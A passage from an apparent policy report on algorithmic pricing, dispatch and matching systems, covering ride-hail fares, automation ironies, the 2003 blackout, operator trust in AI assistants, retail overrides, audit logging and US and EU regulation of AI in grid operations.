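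US evidence on drivers' pay is more limited. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) describes an analysis of three long-term drivers whose pay stayed flat while fares rose. It also reports six test trips on which one driver received 52% of the fares and Uber 46%. Uber's part of the fare can include a charge of nearly 20% for commercial insurance and operations, so its share depends heavily on whether that charge counts as revenue or as a cost.

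Passengers can compare fares more easily than drivers can compare pay. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft showed people very different prices for the same trips. According to BGR's *Uber And Lyft Surge Pricing Is Affecting Some Users More*, volunteers in 17 US states compared quotes on 30 routes, and the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%. One volunteer saw a "discounted" fare of $89.05, and a minute later another saw an ordinary fare of $65.95 for the same route.

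The companies deny using personal data to set prices, and Uber told Consumer Reports that conditions at the exact moment of a request could explain the differences. The gap between the highest and lowest quotes isn't enough to show whether personal data played a role, because with many quotes that gap would be large even if prices varied at random. A stronger test would have the same accounts request the same trip repeatedly, to see whether some accounts consistently get higher quotes.

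### Does better matching reduce waiting?

The platforms' main defence is that better matching benefits everyone. Tang and colleagues argue that it reduces idle time, so drivers complete more trips and earn more. DiDi's tests support this, but the effects are modest.

In the 2026 test, the single network shortened pickup times by 1.84%, or less than seven seconds on a six-minute pickup. The version that kept the solver would save about 17 seconds. The increase in completed trips probably matters more to passengers, because a cancelled trip can delay them by several minutes.

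Driver income also rose, by 2.99%, but the number of completed trips rose by 3.84%, so drivers earned about 0.8% less per trip. Shorter or cheaper trips could explain the drop. DiDi's tests measured pickup times but not how far drivers travelled without a passenger between trips.

The reduction in waiting from better matching may also disappear if more drivers join. Qin and colleagues assume a fixed number of drivers with fixed hours when they equate more time on trips with less waiting. Suppose 100 drivers each work ten hours and together spend 600 hours on trips and pickups, which leaves 40% of their time for waiting. Better matching raises the 600 hours to 624, and waiting falls to 37.6%. If ten more drivers then join and the total stays at 624 hours, waiting rises to 43%, even though the matching is no worse.

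Something similar may have happened in the UK. In most months since 2023, the drivers Binns and colleagues studied spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay drivers for that time, so extra waiting drivers cost it little, and they can shorten passengers' waits. DiDi's tests and the UK audit are compatible, since better matching can help the drivers already on the road without limiting how many compete for the next trip.

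### Why outsiders cannot recompute the price

Outsiders can closely reproduce most prices in Australia's power market from the public bids. They can't do this for a taxi fare or a freight quote, because the platforms don't publish their formulas, the list of available drivers or the estimated probabilities of acceptance.

Locational electricity prices come from the dispatch calculation, but the fares in DiDi's 2022 system came from separate software, and the matching software took them as inputs. Verifying a match would therefore not verify the fare. The freight spot market also has no single price to reproduce, because different shippers pay different prices on the same route on the same day. The published "spot price" is an average. A carrier with an unusually low offer can compare it with that average but can't show that the platform made a mistake.

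A fixed percentage is much easier to check. Under Uber's old UK rule, a driver who knew that a passenger had paid £20 could expect £15. Showing drivers both the passenger's fare and their own pay for every trip would again let them calculate Uber's share, but they still couldn't tell why Uber had charged the passenger that fare.

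## How people supervise, override and lose track of these systems

Drivers and passengers see only the prices a platform offers them. Operators, planners and store managers see more of what the software does, and many are allowed to override it. But they often accept decisions they cannot judge and change others they should have left alone.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising an automated system can be harder than running it by hand. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

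Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner again. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

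Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills the next generation of supervisors would never acquire.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over starts without that knowledge.

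Even highly motivated people watching for faults can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the faults, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Even an alert operator can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible if a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. In the three-node grid described earlier, the correct response to rising demand was to turn down the cheapest plant. An operator judging by what looked acceptable would probably have overridden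 that decision.

The best automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on psychological research, mostly about industrial plants and cockpits. It has no data on grid operators or stock planners, and parts of it apply to them unevenly. A planner who reviews orders once a week may lose skill but has time to think. At the other extreme, Bainbridge accepted that people can't respond to failures that unfold within seconds. She wrote that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

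### Over-reliance, distrust and lost awareness

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways people can fail as supervisors. They can over-rely on automation, depending on it where its assumptions don't hold, or distrust it, rejecting what it can do well. An operator can also lose awareness of the system's state, whatever their level of trust.

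The city from the first section needs 500 MW, and its software calls for 350 MW from the cheap plant outside and 150 MW from plant B inside.

- **Over-reliance:** Hot weather has cut the safe capacity of each line from 350 to 320 MW, but the software still uses the old figure. The operator knows about the heat and accepts the dispatch anyway. Plant B should be producing 180 MW.
- **Unjustified distrust:** The software has the right figures, but the operator cuts plant B to 100 MW because it is expensive. If a line fails, the other will have to carry 400 MW.
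- **Lost awareness:** Plant B has shut down, but the screen has frozen and still shows 150 MW. The operator has good reason to trust the software when it works, but doesn't know that it has stopped.

A better explanation of the dispatch could help in the first two cases, but in the third it would only make the operator more confident in an outdated number.

### An afternoon without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. The task force's fuller account, *August 14th Blackout*, shows how operators at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, lost track of their grid. The alarm program was conventional software in a control system in service since 1995, and no AI was involved.

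| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | the alarm program stalled | no further alarms arrived, and nothing warned operators of the failure |
| 14:32 | a neighbouring company, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected | the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
| 14:41–14:54 | the main server failed, then its backup | automatic messages reached the computer staff, who did not tell the operators |
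| 15:05 | the first of three major lines failed | nothing |
| 15:08 | computer staff restarted the main server | alarms stayed frozen, and the staff did not ask the operators whether they worked |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | two more major lines failed | calls from other companies contradicted the screens |
| 15:42 | an operator told the computer staff about the alarms | the staff learned of the alarm failure for the first time |
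| about 16:06 | the wider cascade began | |

The program had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts kept scrolling but drew flat lines, and the inquiry found no sign that any operator noticed.

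The rest of the control system was still collecting accurate measurements for most of this time, so operators could have searched the screens by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed. Instead, they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed, and trusted their outdated picture of the grid over correct information from outside callers.

A second safeguard failed on the same afternoon. MISO, which oversaw reliability in the area, used a program called a state estimator to turn raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. It then used that picture to simulate possible failures. At about 12:15, the estimator's results showed a large mismatch with the measurements. An analyst switched off the program's automatic five-minute runs to find the cause, fixed the problem, forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the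 program then couldn't produce a solution because it had the wrong status for a second line. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

Working alarms would not have prevented the first three line failures, because the lines were all carrying less than their rated limits when they touched overgrown trees. The first was at 44% of its limit. FirstEnergy also did not routinely simulate the loss of further lines or plants. But the grid no longer met the N-1 requirement after 15:05, and the inquiry concluded that operators needed to act. They had an hour to do so, compared with less than half a minute in Spain in 2025.

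Better communication would have helped only partly. According to NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the computer staff could not have warned anyone for at least the first 40 minutes because they did not know about the failure either. The alarm program needed a separate device to monitor it, which could, for example, send it a test event every minute and ring a bell if no alarm appeared. This simple check would work equally well if the alarm program were a neural network.

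### One operator and a machine-learning assistant

Wenskovitch and colleagues used a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to study trust. Their assistant, ACAT, recommends ways to prevent the overloads or voltage problems that a component's failure would cause. It works out a series of actions by comparing the grid with known stable states, and a neural network checks whether those actions would create new problems.

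The experiment had one expert participant. After a training session on a simulated grid with 118 connection points, he worked through seven scenarios with the assistant and with only an operations manual. The researchers recorded his time, how much he changed on the grid and whether any limits remained broken. They also gave him questionnaires on trust and workload, and used a chest sensor to measure variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises.

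The table's last column compares how much he intervened, based on a score for switching equipment and changing plant output. A lower score is better if the problem is solved.

| Scenario | Time with the assistant | Intervention with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | solved from memory | −48%, from an already tiny score |
| Easy 2 | −78% | +283% |
| Easy 3 | +51% | −13% |
| Medium 4 | +96% | −51% |
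| Medium 5 | +19% | +32% |
| Medium 6 | −49% | +82% |
| Hard 7 | +33% | +55% |

He was slower with the assistant in four scenarios, but in three of those (3, 5 and 7) he used the assistant on his first attempt at the problem, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the delay. A statistical test found no clear effect of the assistant on the time taken.

He had little trust in the assistant, giving it average ratings between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 in five scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. He reported little difference in workload, but his heartbeat suggested that he was making more effort with the assistant in three scenarios and, by some measures, in a fourth.

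Some of this distrust was reasonable. ACAT often recommended cutting off customers, a last resort that he did not need in any scenario. It identified substations by numbers instead of the names operators use, so he had to translate each recommendation. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and the manual allows only 15 minutes for the most serious voltage problems. He also had too little experience with ACAT to know how reliable it was.

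Yet the assistant may have helped in scenario 4, where he needed only half as much intervention. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that it was technically useful there despite his distrust. But he had already solved that scenario once without it, so practice could also explain the difference.

His own judgement also failed once, in scenario 6. He tested a set of actions that removed every violation, but when he carried them out, he skipped one he was sure was unnecessary, and the grid ended up outside its limits. A program that compared the tested plan with the actions taken could have caught the omission.

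The experiment revealed specific faults that developers can fix, but it had only one participant and used an early prototype, so it can't show how operators in general respond to such tools. The participant objected to the advice itself, which suggests that explaining the algorithm would not have been enough.

### Language-model assistants

A language model could put advice into ordinary sentences that use familiar names. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has developed one such assistant, eGridGPT, for control rooms. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) present it together with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. They discuss using generative AI to improve forecasts, estimate conditions where there are no meters, link alarms to possible actions and create displays in response to operators' questions.

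They name hallucination (plausible but false output) among the risks and call for testing, validation and human oversight. How easily someone can catch an error depends on the assistant's task. If it suggests opening a line, the operator can try that in a simulator, as with TenneT's switching tool. But a language model's suggestion may first need to be translated into exact equipment and settings, which can introduce more errors.

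Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose 40 alarms arrive in a minute and the assistant summarises them in three sentences that leave out a failing transformer. Each sentence may be true, and the summary proposes no action that could be simulated. An operator could find the omission only by reading all 40 alarms, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A conventional program could help by listing every high-priority alarm missing from the summary.

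An assistant also can't supply information that its sources lack. If FirstEnergy had asked one at 15:10 on the day of the blackout to summarise its alarm log, an accurate summary would have reported no new alarms. To notice the problem, the assistant would have needed the live measurements or AEP's phone call, and a reason to doubt the log.

Choi and colleagues see it as an advantage that utilities can now depend less on AI experts and concentrate on the model's outputs. That makes adoption easier, but it also means fewer people on site know how such a model tends to fail. A trial in a control room should therefore count missed events and false statements, and time how long operators take to verify an answer, because a survey of whether they like the assistant would not measure any of these.

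### When store managers and packers disagree with the software

Retail provides much more evidence on overrides, because companies make thousands of similar decisions and can measure the results. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended prices had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it more widely but let managers in each country make the final decision.

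In the winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the price recommendations, while managers of franchises followed 46.4%. When they disagreed with a recommendation, both groups more often chose a lower price. The median recommendation was no price cut, but the managers' median cut was 19.9%.

Before the software, managers usually cut a price if the stock was selling too slowly to run out by the end of the campaign. This can lose money. In an invented example, a shop has 600 shirts and eight weeks left. It sells 50 a week at €20 and would sell 75 a week at €12.

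| Price | Shirts sold in eight weeks | Revenue | Shirts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 400 | €8,000 | 200 |
| €12 | 600 | €7,200 | 0 |

The old rule calls for the lower price even if leftover shirts are worth nothing, and the managers seem to have kept following it. In countries where Zara owns its stores, each extra week needed to sell the stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of an override and 10.8% larger changes. The managers' pay doesn't explain this, since it rose with the revenue they generated.

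Zara first displayed the revenue measure that the software was maximising on managers' screens, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the software. When Zara added a reference point to help managers interpret the number, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points.

People also responded to workload in different ways. In own-store countries, each additional price to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of an override, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to override less as their workload rose. Earlier laboratory studies also conflict. One, cited by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, found that busier workers relied more on an algorithm, but a 1972 study cited by Bainbridge found that people overrode the computer more when they were busier. A company therefore can't assume that a busy supervisor will defer to the software, or that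 they will step in.

Adherence to the system's recommendations is a poor measure of supervision. When a manager accepts a price, the record is the same whether they checked it, already had the same price in mind, or clicked without looking.

Software in Alibaba's warehouses tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower. The paper distinguishes workers who had a better solution because they knew something the software didn't from workers who were avoiding a complicated packing task.

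Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to account for workers switching to larger boxes, and randomly assigned orders to the new or old version. They report that among the packages the change targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time instead of 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. A box that is big enough in theory may be a bad choice if a worker struggles to pack it and then fetches another. The overrides slowed the work, but they were useful as data.

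### When a change helps

Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides in a field experiment at a car parts retailer. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that merchants' overrides of the software significantly reduced profitability overall. The merchants did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

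A merchant who knows why customers want a growing product may have an advantage because the product has a short sales history, whereas the records for an old product already contain most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when colleagues pressured them or incentives were badly designed.

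Managers can do harm overall even if they catch most of the software's mistakes, because they may also change good recommendations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Correcting one earns $100, while changing a good one loses $30.

| What the manager changes | Wrong ones corrected | Good ones made worse | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 products of all kinds | 40 | 160 | −$800 |
| 60 new products | 30 | 30 | +$2,100 |

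In the first row, the manager corrects 80% of the errors and still loses money. In the second, the manager finds fewer errors but helps, because half of the changes are right. A company could learn where to allow overrides by randomly blocking some of them and comparing the results, except where blocking one might endanger people or equipment.

Some overrides appear to be habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment on automatic restocking in which store managers constantly postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. This steady pattern in both directions looks more like a preference for their own timing than a response to local knowledge, though local knowledge could explain individual cases.

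The reasons managers give need checking too. According to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some Amazon managers bypassed staffing software because it overreacted to brief lulls and recommended cuts that didn't fit conditions on the floor. If they were right, they had useful information that the software lacked. One also asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was better at a certain job than a slight 67-year-old woman. That manager may have been drawing on experience with two workers or on a prejudice about age and sex, and a log of overrides wouldn't show which. The account is second-hand and doesn't measure whether the managers' decisions were better. It also quotes an Amazon planning document that describes enforcement as the company's most effective tool, but strict enforcement would prevent good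 overrides as well as bad ones.

### Does a person really make the final decision?

Companies often defend automated systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. Having a person decide protects against bad decisions only if that person has enough time, recent practice, information that doesn't come from the same software, and an alternative they can carry out.

People sometimes have enough time to review automated decisions. A Zara manager had more than 200 groups of products to price each week, and spending three minutes on each would take about ten hours. Electricity dispatch that runs every five minutes leaves no time for such a review, and battery owners seem to rarely change their automated bids.

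People need less time to catch absurd results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing programs that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at one penny. Anyone could have stopped those without recalculating the right price, but a simple price limit could have done so too, without anyone watching the screen. People are more useful when a simple limit can't tell a right price from a wrong one, such as a price cut that would be wrong for most products but right for one with a torn seam.

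Supervisors need information that doesn't come through the system they are checking. FirstEnergy's operators got such information by phone, but no procedure required them to check when a caller contradicted the screen. A second display fed by the same server would not have given them independent information. A stock planner might get it from a shop employee who counts the stock on the shelf.

An operator who rejects a dispatch needs an alternative. If plant B's 150 MW is the only way to serve the city safely, refusing the instruction means a shortage or an unsafe line. FirstEnergy's staff faced a similar problem when they finally discussed a full restart of the control system at 15:42. They decided against it because it might take a long time and would leave the operators with even less information while the grid was in danger. A fallback needs testing beforehand, including how long it takes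 to start and what stops working in the meantime.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Stock planners could do this with little risk by placing the orders for a random 1% of products themselves, which would keep them in practice and let them compare their results with the software's. On a power grid, manual dispatch would put customers at risk, so operators have to practise in a simulator. Because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Training should also include failures of the software itself, such as a frozen screen or a recommendation that looks reliable but uses an outdated line limit.

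Defenders of newer tools reply, fairly, that operators already rely on programs they can't recompute by hand. If operators had to be able to recompute every result by hand, they would have to give up the tools that keep the grid secure, and they would make worse decisions.

Familiarity is only one reason operators trust conventional tools. Engineers can also rerun a solver's calculation, compare its cost with a proven lower bound and trace its inputs. These programs often show when they have failed, too. In the hard scenario of the ACAT experiment, the conventional solver could not find a solution, so the participant knew he had to work without it. Some learned models, however, return an answer even when no valid dispatch exists. A shield or a certificate checked by a separate program can provide some of these safeguards for a learned model, so the operator doesn't need to understand every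 step inside it.

The 2003 blackout shows that people can lose track of older tools too. FirstEnergy's alarm program contained no learned model, yet it failed without alerting anyone. MISO's estimator reported its own error, but a person then left it switched off. Any control-room tool, learned or conventional, needs a separate check that it is running and someone responsible for acting on the result.

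When software makes decisions in seconds, the person with the most control over them is usually the one who approved its settings and decided when it should stop. Saying that an operator makes the final decision puts responsibility on someone who may only have been able to watch.

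## Audit, testing and legal duties

After a bad dispatch, an investigator has to work out whether the fault lay with the software, its data, the people who configured it, the operator on shift or the plant that received the instruction. Meter readings alone rarely settle this. The investigator also needs the model's inputs at the time, its version, settings and output, and any changes people made, to compare with what the plants did.

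### One overload, five possible causes

The city from the first section needs 500 MW. Plant B, inside the city, should produce 150 MW, so that either line could carry plant A's 350 MW alone if the other failed. One evening the meters show 390 MW from plant A and 110 MW from plant B. Nothing breaks, but if one line had failed, the other would have been overloaded by 40 MW.

At least five different mistakes lead to these readings. The table gives each pair of outputs in megawatts, with plant A first.

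| What went wrong | Forecast | Line limit in the software | Software's output | Instruction sent | Meter readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was too low | 460 | 350 | 350/110 | 350/110 | 390/110 |
| Someone entered the wrong line limit | 500 | 390 | 390/110 | 390/110 | 390/110 |
| A new version of the model made an error | 500 | 350 | 390/110 | 390/110 | 390/110 |
| The operator cut plant B's output | 500 | 350 | 350/150 | 390/110 | 390/110 |
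| Plant B did not follow its instruction | 500 | 350 | 350/150 | 350/150 | 390/110 |

In the first and last rows, plant A's automatic controls supplied the missing 40 MW.

If the company kept everything except the line limit, the wrong limit and the faulty model would leave identical records. The investigator could rerun a conventional solver with a limit of 390 MW and get 390/110, but this would prove only that a wrong limit could have caused the overload, not that anyone entered one. The company wouldn't know whether to change how staff enter limits or to withdraw the new model.

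If the instruction is missing, nobody can tell whether the operator or plant B's owner was at fault. Recomputing the result doesn't help, because the software was right in either case.

A missing output does less harm because the investigator can regenerate it by running the same software version on the same inputs, as long as the software always gives the same answer. A language-model agent may give a different answer each time, so its log has to include the answer, the prompt and every document the agent read.

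The model version matters most after the company has replaced it. The new version may return the correct 350/150, but the investigator needs the old one to search for other evenings on which it made the same mistake. Getting the old version is harder when the software belongs to someone else. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) note in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper, that AI spreads responsibility across utilities, vendors and developers, some of which may not exist in the long term. A utility that buys a forecasting service should therefore have the right to a copy of each version, or at least to have the vendor rerun it.

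Storage is a small obstacle to keeping dispatch records. A system that dispatches every five minutes produces 105,120 cases a year. If each took up 50 megabytes, a year's cases would need about 5 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Matching the records can take more work than storing them. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had to piece together thousands of data items to establish the order of events, and they recommended recorders with synchronised clocks.

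A complete log also lets an investigator change one input and rerun the case, as MISO's market monitor did after the September 2025 shortage.

### What utilities and regulators know today

Many utilities may be unable to do anything similar for their AI systems. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what such a system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement. It is also not direct evidence about dispatch, because the uses in the article include forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first.

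Regulators are still finding out which systems exist. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, so the first reports are due in mid-November. The regulators think that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

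Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the commission's order, which lists concerns including hallucinations, bias, wrong configuration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The last term presumably means that a system works well until conditions change slightly. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with widely accepted governance frameworks. After the first report, utilities must file another every six months, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission plans to use the reports to decide what regulation is needed, though its chairman acknowledged that some uses of AI may bring net benefits.

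The inventories may contain little about dispatch. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The order covers utilities, while NYISO, which FERC regulates, runs the state's wholesale dispatch. The commission would also need a decision log to find out what a utility's learned forecast was on the evening of an overload, because an inventory can show only that the utility uses one.

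The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. Taken literally, this includes the linear programme that has dispatched power plants for decades. Two utilities with the same software could therefore file very different lists, depending on how they read the definition.

Connecticut may also investigate how its utilities use AI. The state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel have asked the utility regulator to open an inquiry, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said his office knows the utilities use AI but that the extent is not public. The petition asks for details of each system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved.

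### Testing before the software takes control

A company can run new software alongside the existing system without letting it control anything, as PJM did with its conventional day-ahead software in 2025. Such a trial uses live data, with missing measurements and late forecasts that a prepared test set may not include, and mistakes do little harm.

A parallel run reveals less about rare failures. Suppose a dispatch model runs in parallel for 30 days and makes no serious error in 8,640 five-minute decisions. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 8,640, or one every ten days. Even a year without a serious error would only rule out rates above about one every four months. The rule also assumes that decisions are independent, but consecutive dispatches are nearly identical, so the real evidence is weaker.

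A parallel trial also can't show the effects of the software's own actions. If a switching agent proposes opening a line at 2 p.m., the real line stays closed, and the agent's 2:05 decision is based on data from a grid where nothing was switched. The trial therefore tests single decisions rather than a plan. For the same reason, it would not reveal the kind of price loop described earlier.

Replaying past emergencies makes up for some of this. Engineers feed the records of a real event into the software and simulate the effect of its decisions. They can test dozens of emergencies in an afternoon and add faults, such as a frozen measurement or a line that the software wrongly lists as in service. Starting the replay before the emergency also shows whether the software would have detected the danger in time to act.

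When dispatch software is tested on a replay of a past emergency, the result depends on the simulator. A replay of the Iberian blackout in a simulator that treats voltage as constant would leave out the voltage rise that caused the collapse. The records also reflect what operators did at the time, so once the software chooses differently, the later records no longer apply and the simulator has to calculate what happens next. A learned model needs a further precaution because it may have trained on the same emergency and do well on the replay without being able to handle a new one.

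Neither method determines how much testing a system needs. Idaho National Laboratory proposes starting from the worst the software could do. Stewart and colleagues contrast AI that operates protection equipment by itself with AI that writes energy reports for customers. They recommend a fallback and a manual mode for the protection system, and accept more automation for the reports.

The laboratory has since turned this into a procedure for utilities. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, set out five steps:

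1. Identify a business problem that AI might solve.
2. Choose a use of AI from a catalogue that sorts uses by consequence (low, moderate, high or highest) and by how mature the technology is.
3. Assess whether the organisation is ready, including its data, staff, budget and ability to manage risk.
4. Plan the system in detail and decide whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
5. Choose safeguards that match the consequences of failure.

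A utility can complete the first two steps and the risk questions in a single session, and may stop there.

This assessment can catch a danger that no accuracy test would. A demand forecast that only appears on an operator's screen can do limited damage. If the utility later connects the same model to a program that automatically cuts off customers in a shortage, its accuracy is unchanged, but an error does much more harm. The assessment can't measure how often the model fails, though, and because the utility fills in the workbook itself, the ratings leave out any failure its team didn't think of.

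Utilities differ in how well they can test tools. According to Stewart and colleagues, large utilities can try several in their own test facilities or with research institutions, while small ones mostly buy finished products and often have too little bargaining power to make a vendor change them.

### Binding standards and advice in the United States

NERC's reliability standards are binding on the companies that run the North American grid, but its white papers and guidelines are not. Companies therefore don't have to follow the advice in its 2024 white paper on adopting AI and machine learning tools in real-time operations. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, is also voluntary. According to Wills in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, it sets out four principles for managing AI in industrial control systems, the first of which is to understand the technology.

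NERC's advice can lead to binding rules, as recent work on data centres shows. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes a non-binding guideline and an industry alert as an interim step between NERC's technical papers on large electricity users and future standards. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July, then required NERC to file one or more new or modified standards by 31 December 2026.

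The "computational load" in that proceeding's title is the electricity that computing facilities use. The proceeding covers this demand and risks such as its sudden loss, as happened with data centres in Virginia in 2024, but not the use of AI in the control room. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues wrote that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and that standards would not keep pace with adoption, and the FERC order does not fill that gap.

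Existing standards still apply to a company that adopts AI, because they regulate the task, whatever technology performs it. For example, NERC standard TOP-010 requires grid companies to have a monitor that warns operators when their alarm program fails, whether that program is conventional or uses machine learning. Such a monitor would have helped FirstEnergy in 2003. But a standard written this way doesn't require companies to keep old versions of a model or to test a new one on past emergencies.

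### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties of this kind only for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. One of these is AI intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the design, and make the systems accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The systems must log events automatically, and both providers and the companies using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is enough for most investigations that start promptly, but investigating slow-moving problems requires longer records. Eschenbaum, for example, used 11 months of bids to look for coordination between batteries.

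These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including electricity. Systems already in service before that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

It is also unclear whether the definition covers dispatch itself. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A grid can't function without dispatch, so on this reading the program that decides what every plant produces would not be high-risk, even though a small program that watches for overloads could be. A court might disagree, because the preamble is not binding and the definition in the Act is wider.

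The table applies the Act's wording to the software described so far. The answers are interpretations, not rulings.

| Software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional dispatch solver | probably not | the Commission's guidance excludes some established optimisation methods from its definition of AI |
| Learned forecast used in dispatch | unclear | a large error could endanger supply, but the forecast protects nothing directly |
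| Agent that switches lines to relieve overloads | probably yes | it protects equipment, and its failure could damage lines or cut off customers |
| Battery autobidder | probably not | its purpose is to earn money in the market |
| Stock-ordering policy | generally not | the Act lists no such use |
| Passenger fares and freight quotes | generally not | the Act lists no such use |
| Matching and paying drivers | possibly | a separate category covers the management of workers |

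Whether the Act's list covers the last row depends on how the program works. The list includes AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of work, or that assigns tasks based on a person's behaviour or characteristics. A program that uses only drivers' locations would probably not be covered. One that gives fewer trips to drivers who are predicted to cancel probably would be, and a program that sets drivers' pay might be too.

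Drivers have a more direct route under another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through digital platforms the right to an explanation of automated decisions about their work, including their pay. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions, but that provision does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because an AI system cut off its street could not use it to demand an explanation.

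Autobidders and ordering software fall mostly outside these duties, but other rules still apply, such as competition law and Australia's requirement to give a reason for each rebid. None of these rules creates a general duty to test the software or to keep records that would let an outsider reconstruct its decisions.

### What delay costs

Testing and record-keeping can delay tools that would prevent outages or save money. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research organisation, describes some of these benefits. Congestion on US power lines costs more than $20 billion a year, partly because operators use fixed, cautious line limits. Machine-learning models could set higher limits when cool or windy weather allows. Adoption is slow. In surveys that CSIS cites, 70% of grid operators used AI for planning and equipment maintenance, but only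 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand.

CSIS points out that people find it difficult to verify a black-box system's output before acting on it. It recommends safeguards, including common standards, simulated copies of the grid and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new tools under supervision. For example, a model that set a line's limit at 390 MW when the safe value was 350 MW would cause the same overload as in the five-cause example.

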